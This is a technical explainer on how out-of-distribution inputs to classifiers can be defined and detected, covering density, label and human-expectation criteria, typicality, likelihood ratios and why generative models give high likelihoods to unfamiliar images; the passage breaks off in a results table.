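# How to define out-of-distribution inputs: density, label and human-expectation criteria compared

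## Background: distributions, classifiers and detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that falls outside what a machine-learning model's training prepared it for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. None of its labels fits, but the classifier still returns the name of a dish, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector, a rule meant to recognise such inputs so that the system can reject them or hand them to a person.

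Researchers do not agree on which inputs a detector should catch. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) noted general agreement that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is important, but little consensus on how to define them formally. The definition determines which inputs a detector should reject, and therefore whether a given detector works well.

### Training distributions and classifiers

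Suppose a team collects photographs of cats, dogs and trucks from the internet and uses them to train an image classifier. The process that produced the photographs (what people like to photograph, with what cameras, in what light) makes some images likely and others very unlikely. The training distribution describes these probabilities. Nobody observes it directly; the team has only a finite sample from it, the training set.

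In symbols, the distribution is P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its class. P(X) describes the inputs alone, P(Y) gives the share of each class, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each class for a particular input. Most training assumes that the inputs a model receives later will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

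For each image the classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for image $x$, the probability of that class is

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Raising the cat logit to 6 increases the probability of cat to 98%.

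Two features of this formula cause trouble. The probabilities sum to 1 over the training classes, so a classifier shown a photograph of a fox must divide 100% among cat, dog and truck. The exponential function also grows quickly, so modest differences between logits produce large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average.

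### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The simplest widely used score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class. If the MSP is above the threshold, the system accepts the input and uses the prediction; otherwise it rejects the input. The image with logits 4, 2 and 0 has an MSP of 86.7%, so the detector accepts it at a threshold of 80% and rejects it at 90%. Some writers instead use a score that rises as an input looks more OOD, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) does in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

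Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline for predicting whether a classifier has made an error and whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It did fairly well on both tasks. The digit classifier was highly confident on noise but usually even more confident on real digits, so MSP still separated the two groups reasonably well. Detection depends on how inputs rank against each other, so even a probability of 91% can be a low score for a particular model.

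The usual measure of that ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) input gets a more in-distribution score than a random OOD input. An input is ID if it is not OOD under the criterion in use. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

In an invented example, five test photographs of cats, dogs and trucks have MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.62. Five photographs of foxes, which the tester counts as OOD, have MSPs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.41. There are 25 ways to pair one ID photograph with one fox photograph. The ID photographs at 0.99 and 0.97 have higher MSPs than all five fox photographs, those at 0.93 and 0.88 are higher than four each, and the one at 0.62 is higher than two. The ID photograph therefore has the higher MSP in 20 of the 25 pairs,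 which gives an AUROC of 80%.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a working detector needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just under the lowest ID score, 0.62. Three of the five foxes score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 60%.

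A detector can have a fairly good AUROC and a very poor FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with random noise as the OOD data. The AUROC was 84.3%, but the FPR95 was 99.2%, meaning that the threshold that accepted 95% of the real photographs also accepted nearly all the noise. This happened because the noise scored below most real photographs but above the least confident few per cent, which set the threshold. Their improved detector, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before computing the score. It reduced FPR95 on this test to 1.0%.

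Before computing either measure, someone has to mark each test input as ID or OOD. How to mark an input is often not obvious, though it looked obvious in the fox example.

### Why "from a different distribution" does not settle a single case

The most literal definition of OOD compares distributions. *Explanation Shift* (2023) formally defines a new dataset as OOD if the distribution of its inputs differs from that of the training inputs. This definition applies to datasets, but a detector has to evaluate one input at a time, and two different distributions can produce the same input.

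Suppose cats, dogs and trucks each make up a third of the training distribution, and a second collection, from a dog show, is 90% dogs, 5% cats and 5% trucks, with each kind photographed as in training. The distributions differ, so the dog-show collection is OOD by the literal definition. If a photograph is equally likely to come from either source and turns out to show a dog, the probability that it came from the dog show is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.333), or about 73%. The image can't establish which source it came from, and there is no reason to reject it if the classifier handles dogs well.

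The answer also depends on the alternative distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) takes up Christopher Bishop's older observation that OOD detection amounts to choosing between two models of an input's source, the training distribution and some other one. If the second source is a truck depot where only 5% of the photographs show dogs, rather than the dog show, the chance that the same dog photograph came from it falls from 73% to 13%.

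Experimenters can mislabel inputs when they create OOD data. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* examines a common procedure in which each input is a list of independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the experimenter adds a fixed shift to produce anomalies. Many shifted points stay within the original range. If the shift is 0.1 in each of five coordinates, the chance that a point stays inside is 0.9^5, or about 59%. An experimenter who labels every shifted point as OOD therefore penalises a detector for accepting valid inputs.

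Something similar may explain one of the weaker results in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. They trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and used MSP to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which they attributed to weblogs being closer in style to newswire. The low figure is hard to blame on the detector alone, since many weblog sentences would not look out of place in a newspaper. No detector can avoid such errors where two distributions overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe the existing theory as highly pessimistic even though detection works reasonably well in practice.

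Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this "difference-in-distribution" definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*. They worry that an ambiguous term may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The literal definition makes this mistake easy because almost any two collections of data differ somehow, and a detector that copes with one difference may be useless against another.

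Farquhar and Gal replace the single notion of OOD data with four types, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. The names alone suggest, respectively, training data altered by, for example, blur, data from a neighbouring source, data from whatever the training distribution leaves out, and artificially constructed data. They ask researchers to state which kinds of shift their work covers.

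### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Papers far more often use a coarser division into two kinds of shift. One is covariate shift, in which inputs look different or are distributed differently but the correct label for each input stays the same (P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not). In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

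Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent from training, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. Yang and colleagues describe it formally as a change in P(Y), the distribution of classes, which also changes P(X), whereas Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. Read literally, the second definition also covers cases where no new class appears but the meaning of an existing label changes.

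The division matters because engineers usually want opposite behaviour in the two cases. A good classifier should still recognise the dog in the raincoat but decline to classify the fox. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the detection of semantic shift as the mainstream task. They also define OOD detection more loosely, as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" allow for exceptions. In medical imaging, a hospital may want a system to reject anything that deviates from its training data, even when all the diseases are familiar.

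### Four images and three criteria

Suppose the earlier classifier was trained on sharp photographs of cats, dogs and trucks, and now receives four images: a clear photograph of a cat, which it labels correctly; a badly blurred photograph of a cat, which it also labels correctly; an ordinary photograph of a dog, which it labels a cat; and a photograph of a fox, which it labels a dog. Three competing criteria can be used to decide which of these images are OOD.

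Under the density criterion, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable or atypical under the distribution of the training inputs. Under the label criterion, an input is OOD if its true class does not appear in the training set. Under the human-expectation criterion, an input is OOD if the model's prediction does not match what a person would expect, in which case the system should reject it.

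| Image | Prediction | Density | Label | Human expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | ID | ID | ID |
| Blurred cat | cat | OOD | ID | ID |
| Ordinary dog | cat | ID | ID | OOD |
| Fox | dog | OOD | OOD | OOD |

The fox is the least certain entry in the density column, because foxes resemble dogs and a fox photograph could land close to a well-populated part of the training distribution, whatever its true class. The blurred cat's entry also depends on the training set, since the image would not be unusual if the set contained enough blurred photographs. The last column depends on the classifier's prediction, so a better classifier that recognised the dog would move the same image from OOD to ID.

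The argument for counting a misclassified image of an ordinary dog as OOD is that a wrong answer harms the user whether or not the image was unusual. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes a similar argument for what it calls out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs on which its prediction is correct. It warns that very good results on standard OOD tests can give a false impression of safety.

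Cases like the blurred cat and the misread dog also occur in real data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic radar images and then tested on other collections, including real radar images, radar images from a different viewing geometry, non-radar images, and random noise. The degree to which an OOD algorithm treated each collection as outlying did not correlate well with how accurately the classifier handled it.

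The choice of criterion also changes the measured quality of a detector. The ten invented scores show this if the ID photograph at 0.62 is the blurred cat and the one at 0.93 is the misread dog. The other three ID photographs are typical and correctly classified, and all three criteria count the five foxes as OOD. The label criterion gives the AUROC of 80% and FPR95 of 60% already worked out. The density criterion moves the blurred cat to the OOD side, where a low score is correct, so AUROC rises to 92% and FPR95 drops to 17%. The human-expectation criterion returns the blurred cat to the ID side and makes the misread dog OOD. The dog's high score is now an error, and the detector has an AUROC of 75% and an FPR95 of 67%.

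## The density criterion: inputs that are improbable under the training data

Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) contains an early form of the density criterion. Engineers at the time found it hard to show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. Bishop pointed to novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors. He described a way to measure novelty and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

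A density model estimates the probability density p(x) of the training distribution at any input x. An input counts as novel if p(x) is at or below a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) restate this method in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* and give the example of a threshold that accepts 95% of the distribution.

A density model is trained on inputs alone, so nobody has to label them, collect examples of OOD inputs or decide what task the system will perform. The same model could screen inputs for a classifier that names animals and a program that estimates their weight. But because the criterion doesn't take the task into account, it rejects the blurred cat from the earlier table even though the classifier labels the cat correctly.

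### Low density and zero density

For a continuous quantity such as height, a density gives the probability per unit of length rather than the probability of any one exact value, which is zero. For more than one quantity, it gives the probability per unit of area or volume.

The standard Gaussian is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is 0.399 at the peak and 0.058 at −1.96 and 1.96, so a threshold of 0.058 accepts the values between those two points, which hold 95% of the probability. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the accepted region a density level set and notes that finding it is equivalent to finding the smallest region with the required probability.

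The words "smallest region" matter because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. For a standard normal distribution, one such region is the whole line except the strip between −0.063 and 0.063. A detector built on that region would reject the values with the highest density and accept a value of 50. The reason to prefer the density threshold is that its region has the smallest total length, so the rule depends on how one measures length.

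A 95% threshold also rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs by design. Some researchers therefore separate outlier detection from OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low-density input does not necessarily mean the distribution has shifted. A very strange photograph of a cat, for example, may be a rare sample from the same distribution.

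Lowering the threshold to zero gives a stricter definition. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines an input as OOD if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs with density above zero. In other words, an OOD input could not have come from the training distribution. The strange cat is then ID however rare it is, and nobody has to choose an arbitrary percentage.

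We cannot tell from a finite training set which unseen inputs are impossible. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) instead looks for a simple region such that a new input from the same distribution falls outside it with at most some chosen probability, so the boundary still depends on a chosen percentage.

Noise causes a second problem. Le Lan and Dinh observe that adding even slight Gaussian noise to images gives every possible image a density above zero, so none lies outside the support. N(0, 1) also has a density above zero everywhere. Its density at 50 is about 10^−543, so 50 is ID under the support definition.

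### The typical set

Low density can also be a poor indicator of which inputs a distribution rarely produces. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and probability is counterintuitive in so many dimensions. A simpler case is a list of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from N(0, 1).

For lists of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the origin, where all 1,000 numbers are zero. The squared distance of a list from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares, each of which averages 1, so the usual distance is about √1000, or 31.6. About 95% of lists lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a distance of 31.6, but in practice no sample lands near the origin.

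This happens because the region near the origin has so little volume. A thin shell at distance 15.8 from the origin has a density about 10^163 times higher than an equally thin shell at distance 31.6, but its volume is about 10^301 times smaller, so it contains a negligible share of the probability. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a Gaussian whose centre is a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it.

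Nalisnick and colleagues propose that a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region from which samples actually come. For a single input $x$, membership requires

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. In the example with 1,000 numbers, $H$ is about 1,419, and most samples have a value of $-\log p(x)$ within 45 of it. The value at the origin is 919. The typicality rule therefore calls the origin OOD, whereas the density threshold calls it the most ordinary point there is. The two rules disagree even though the distribution is known exactly.

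Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ from the training inputs and set $\epsilon$ by repeatedly resampling held-out data. Their rule rejects inputs with unusually high or unusually low density. They acknowledge that it can fail if the typical set of the OOD source lies inside the model's typical set.

The typicality test also uses only an input's density, and very different inputs can have the same density. A list with one entry of 31.6 and 999 zeros lies at the usual distance from the origin, so it passes the test, even though a single draw of 31.6 from N(0, 1) is so improbable that nobody would ever observe one.

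Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. They consider a long series of trials that each succeed with probability 75%. With 100 trials, a typical series has about 75 successes, and about 2.4 × 10^23 different series have exactly 75. The series of 100 successes is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular series with 75.

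Suppose one of the 75-success series in the typical set is replaced with the all-success series. The new set is the same size and has a slightly higher total probability. If a set can mark the boundary because it is small and highly probable, the new set qualifies at least as well, and it classifies the all-success series as ID. Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should require a set whose elements have nearly equal probabilities, as those of the typical set do.

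### How density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection to both density thresholds and typical sets that arises even in one dimension. Suppose a waiting time x, in minutes, has density e^(−x) for x > 0. The density is 0.905 at x = 0.1 and 0.050 at x = 3, so a detector with a density threshold of 0.1 accepts the short wait and rejects the long one.

Someone else records the same waits as u = 1 − e^(−x). No information is lost, since each value of x corresponds to exactly one value of u. The short wait becomes u = 0.095 and the long one u = 0.950. To find the density of u, divide the density of x by the rate at which u changes with x:

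$$p(u) = \frac{p(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{e^{-x}}{e^{-x}} = 1$$

Every wait now has a density of 1. The new scale spreads out short waits, which were crowded together, and compresses long ones. Probabilities do not change. A wait between 3 and 3.1 minutes has a probability of 0.0047 on either scale, but the interval is 0.1 wide in x and 0.0047 wide in u. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can find an outlier in u, because every point has the same density.

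Changing the scale to v = (1 − e^(−2x))/2 reverses the ranking. The density of v is e^x, which is 1.1 for the short wait and 20 for the long one. Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, under mild conditions, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates produces almost any chosen pattern of densities. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

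Le Lan and Dinh borrow a principle from classification. A photograph contains the same information after encryption, and a perfect classifier with unlimited data would give both versions the same label. They argue that whether an input is an outlier should likewise stay the same under any continuous, reversible change of representation. Density-based rules violate this principle even with a perfect density model, so better density estimation cannot fix them.

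Le Lan and Dinh argue that density can mislead a detector even if nobody rescales the data on purpose, because the ordinary representation already depends on many choices, such as how manufacturers tune cameras and how software compresses or shrinks images. They construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. White and black have the same density, because the black pixels occupy about a thousand times as much of the colour space. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold singles out a slightly lighter shade of near-black.

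Zhang and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to inputs outside the support of the distribution, because stretching or compressing a scale cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one. They think it reasonable to assume that photographs of house numbers lie outside the support of a distribution of animal and vehicle images, though they concede that nobody can test this. Le Lan and Dinh doubt such assumptions because of the effect of noise.

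The argument also does not apply directly to discrete data such as text, where each item has a probability instead of a density. Le Lan and Dinh see a similar problem there, because the probabilities depend on how one divides the text into units.

### Testing against every alternative

Statisticians would describe all these rules as hypothesis tests on a single sample, and Gao, He and colleagues (2025) set out OOD detection this way in *TSRE*. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it did not. The detector's score is the test statistic, and the rejection region is the set of scores that lead to rejection. The density rule uses p(x) as its statistic, and the typicality rule uses the gap between −log p(x) and the entropy.

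The alternative hypothesis, that an input did not come from the training distribution, covers every other distribution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can do well against all of them. For practically any test statistic, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector performs no better than guessing, even if it models the training distribution perfectly.

The proof works because a statistic reduces each input to one number. Suppose the ID data are pairs of independent draws from N(0, 1), which form a round cloud on a plane, and the statistic is density, which here depends only on distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues construct OOD data by moving each point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance, so that (0.6, 0.8), for example, becomes (0.71, 0.71). The points now form a line instead of a cloud, but their densities have exactly the same distribution as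 before. A density detector therefore has an AUROC of 50%. The typicality test does no better, because it also depends only on density.

*GradPCA* (2025) contains a similar "no free lunch" theorem. Such results support Farquhar and Gal's request that researchers state which kinds of shift their work covers, but they do not imply that detectors fail on the OOD inputs people care about.

### The likelihood ratio and the unknown alternative

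If the alternative is known, a detector can compare two densities instead of examining one. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1), a bell curve of the same shape centred on 2. The points 2 and −2 have the same ID density, 0.054, so a density threshold must treat them alike. The likelihood ratio divides the OOD density by the ID density:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

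The ratio is e^2, or about 7.4, at 2 and e^(−6), or about 0.0025, at −2. The point 2 is at the centre of the OOD distribution and is much more likely to have come from that distribution than from the ID one. The point −2 is unusual for an ID input but far more unusual for an OOD one, so a detector should accept it.

None of this follows from the ID distribution, which is symmetric and offers no reason to distinguish 2 from −2. The assumed alternative decides the answer, as it did for the dog-show photograph:

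| Assumed OOD distribution | Ratio at 2 | Ratio at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1) | 7.4 | 0.0025 |
| N(−2, 1) | 0.0025 | 7.4 |
| N(0, 9), a wider curve with the same centre | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A ratio detects OOD inputs better than the density score when its assumption about them is correct, but worse when the assumption is wrong. If the OOD inputs come from N(2, 1), as the ratio in the first row assumes, that ratio has an AUROC of 92%, compared with 86% for the density score. If they come from N(−2, 1) instead, the density score's AUROC is still 86%, but the ratio's falls to 8%, much worse than guessing.

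In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Andi Zhang and Damon Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method for detecting OOD inputs. Other researchers had introduced likelihood ratios as patches after finding that trained density models gave some OOD images higher densities than ID images. Zhang and Wischik argue that this finding is not a paradox. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The OOD inputs then cluster where the ID density is highest, so a density detector has an AUROC of only 6%, even with a perfect model of the ID data.

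Their main argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of ID inputs, the likelihood-ratio test misses the fewest OOD inputs. Because this holds for every share, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same lemma and notes that benchmarks test this two-way classification between ID and OOD inputs whether the OOD inputs come from a new class, a corruption or a different domain.

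Zhang and Wischik reach the same conclusion using Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, the probability that an input is OOD rises steadily with its likelihood ratio. In the example with N(2, 1), an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being OOD if half of all inputs are OOD, and a 7% chance if 1% are. α affects where to put the threshold but not how inputs rank.

Zhang and colleagues show that, because the ratio is optimal, a wrong model of the ID data can detect OOD inputs better than a correct one if its errors happen to make its density resemble the ratio. A model that wrongly placed the ID data around −10 would achieve an AUROC of 92% against N(2, 1), compared with 86% for the true density. Its density falls steadily from left to right over the relevant range, so it ranks inputs as the ratio would.

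The ratio also avoids the objection about coordinates, because changing from x to u divides the ID density and the OOD density by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider density ratios more promising than density alone.

Bishop's original threshold is a special case. He interpreted it as a ratio in which the OOD density is constant, so OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. A density that is constant in x is not constant in u, so anyone who picks a scale and applies a density threshold has also picked an OOD density, usually without noticing.

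Teaching material by Valdenegro-Toro describes density estimation on the training set as, in theory, the best possible method of OOD detection. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves a narrower result, that ranking inputs by ID density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed in the space where density is measured. Real OOD inputs are rarely distributed this way; a wildlife classifier, for example, is more likely to receive a photograph of an unfamiliar animal than an image of random pixels.

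The ratio is hard to apply in practice because the true alternative distribution is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that this distribution would have to represent every class outside the training set, and instead uses a proxy built from a separate collection of outliers. Zhang and Wischik list several other proxies, including training images altered to keep the background but lose the main content, and a distribution derived from how well a standard program compresses each image. They leave open how well a proxy chosen for one kind of OOD data works on other kinds.

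*GradPCA* instead uses the support of the training distribution as its criterion, because the best detector for inputs outside the support does not depend on the OOD distribution. This avoids having to guess the OOD distribution, but the support must be known and the OOD inputs must lie outside it.

A proxy also weakens the original appeal of the density criterion, which was that it needed only the training inputs. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes the proxy as incorporating a human, subjective understanding of what OOD data are like. A team that expects unfamiliar animals will choose a different proxy from one that expects faulty cameras, so their detectors may disagree about the same photograph even if both teams have the same training data and a perfect model of it.

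## Testing the density criterion with generative models

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so a test of the density criterion needs a model of p(x). Researchers usually train a generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Many generative models also assign a density to any image, called the image's likelihood under the model. A typical test has four steps:

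1. Choose two collections of images of the same size, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) as ID data and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as OOD data.
2. Train the model on CIFAR-10 images, without their labels, by adjusting its parameters to make the average of log p(x) as high as possible.
3. Compute log p(x) for SVHN images and for CIFAR-10 images held out of training.
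4. Compute the AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in which the CIFAR-10 image has the higher likelihood.

This procedure counts every SVHN image as OOD because of the collection it came from, whatever its true density.

Many of these tests use normalizing flows, which convert an image, through a chain of reversible steps, into a list of numbers that should resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The image's density is the Gaussian density of that list, multiplied by a factor for how much the steps stretch space around the image. A diffusion model learns to remove artificial noise from training images, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise. Its error in denoising an image can stand in for that image's likelihood.

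### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues ran this test with a flow model called Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow's training images | Held-out images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
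|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model gave higher likelihoods to images unlike anything in its training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house-number image was therefore about 10^994 times that of a typical held-out photograph. A detector that rejects inputs with low likelihoods does worse than guessing on such pairs of datasets.

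The result did not depend on a few outliers, and it also appeared with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

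Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, like the narrow bell curve inside a wider one in the previous section. For a flow that stretches space equally around every image, they estimated SVHN's advantage in average log-likelihood as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

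The three numbers are the amounts by which SVHN's variance is lower than CIFAR-10's in each colour channel, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and the α terms depend on the trained weights. The α terms are squared, so they cannot be negative, and the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. Nalisnick et al. call the approximation crude, but it correctly predicted that making images greyer would raise their likelihood.

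### Image complexity and likelihood ratios

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attributed the failures of likelihood-based detection mainly to input complexity. Simple images, such as a digit on a plain background, tend to receive high likelihoods. To study this effect, they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, as described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

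Their repair measures complexity by the size of the compressed image file. If b(x) is the model's bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed size in the same unit, the OOD score is

$$S(x) = b(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a compression program needs 5.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.5 for a house number (invented figures). Subtracting these from Glow's averages gives OOD scores of 3.46 − 5.5 = −2.04 for the photograph and 2.39 − 3.5 = −1.11 for the house number. The house number now scores higher, as it should.

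A compressor produces short files for images to which it implicitly assigns high probability. The score is therefore a likelihood ratio that uses the compressor as a proxy for the OOD distribution, like the proxies mentioned earlier. Ren and colleagues used a model trained on altered training images as their proxy, and Schirrmeister and colleagues used one trained on a broad collection of images. Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs of 99.7% and 91.2% for Ren's ratio on two tests, and report that their own score performs comparably to or better than several leading methods.

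Like any likelihood ratio, the complexity correction helps only with some OOD inputs. It makes simple OOD images easier to detect, but noisy or heavily textured ones have a large compressed size, which lowers their OOD score and may cause the detector to miss them.

### What normalizing flows learn

Complexity predicts which images receive high likelihoods but does not explain why a model trained on clothing should assign high likelihoods to digits. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look for the reason in a flow's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design and training. They prove that for practically any density model and any finite set of other images, there is a second model that gives the training images the same densities and the other images arbitrarily high densities. Both models have the same likelihood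 on the training set, so which one is learned must depend on the flow's inductive biases.

Many flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups, often in a checkerboard pattern, then leaves one group unchanged and uses it to predict the other. It subtracts the prediction and magnifies what remains. An accurate prediction leaves a small remainder, which the layer can magnify strongly, and this raises the likelihood. Since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, a layer trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a digit. Prediction is easiest in large patches of one colour, which explains why simpler images get higher likelihoods.

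Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they made layers predict one half of an image from the other. The first layer of a flow trained on clothing images predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, but later layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it.

They then restricted how much information could pass through the networks inside each layer. This reversed the ranking for clothing and digits, but a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, still gave slightly higher likelihoods to house numbers. Training flows on image features instead of pixels helped more. Each image was represented by 1,792 numbers from EfficientNet, a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers achieved AUROCs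 close to 100%, but one trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 73% against house numbers (SVHN).

Some of this improvement comes from the features, which already reflect distinctions between kinds of objects. The detector no longer relies on the ID images alone, and its densities depend on the chosen representation. Coupling layers can't fully explain the failures, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders don't have them and fail on the same pairs.

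### Typicality as explanation and repair

The typicality test also rejects inputs with unusually high likelihoods, so it can reject images of house numbers that average 2.4 bits per dimension when CIFAR-10 photographs average about 3.5 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a generalised version of the test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed. They concluded that the earlier failures were not unequivocal evidence of a badly calibrated model.

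However, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the test's results for the same pair of collections varied drastically between types of generative model. This variation is hard to explain if the test measures only a property of the ID data. Kirichenko and colleagues count this test among those designed for batches, and object that such tests assume the images in a batch are either all ID or all OOD, which is rarely realistic.

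Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on the feature examined. In the earlier example with 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian, the all-zero list is very unusual in its distance from the origin, but its entries average 0, as one would expect of a typical list.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, compared likelihood and typicality on images with corruptions such as noise, blur or changes in contrast. The objects stay the same, so this tests covariate shift. Their typicality score is the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the likelihood changes when the image changes slightly. A combined score adds the image's distances from the training average on the two measures. The table gives average AUROCs over all corruptions and severity levels. CovariateFlow is their own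 flow, which models an image's fine detail given its coarse content.

| Detector | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| Glow, typicality | 41.6% | 51.0% |
| Glow, combined score | 69.3% | 64.5% |
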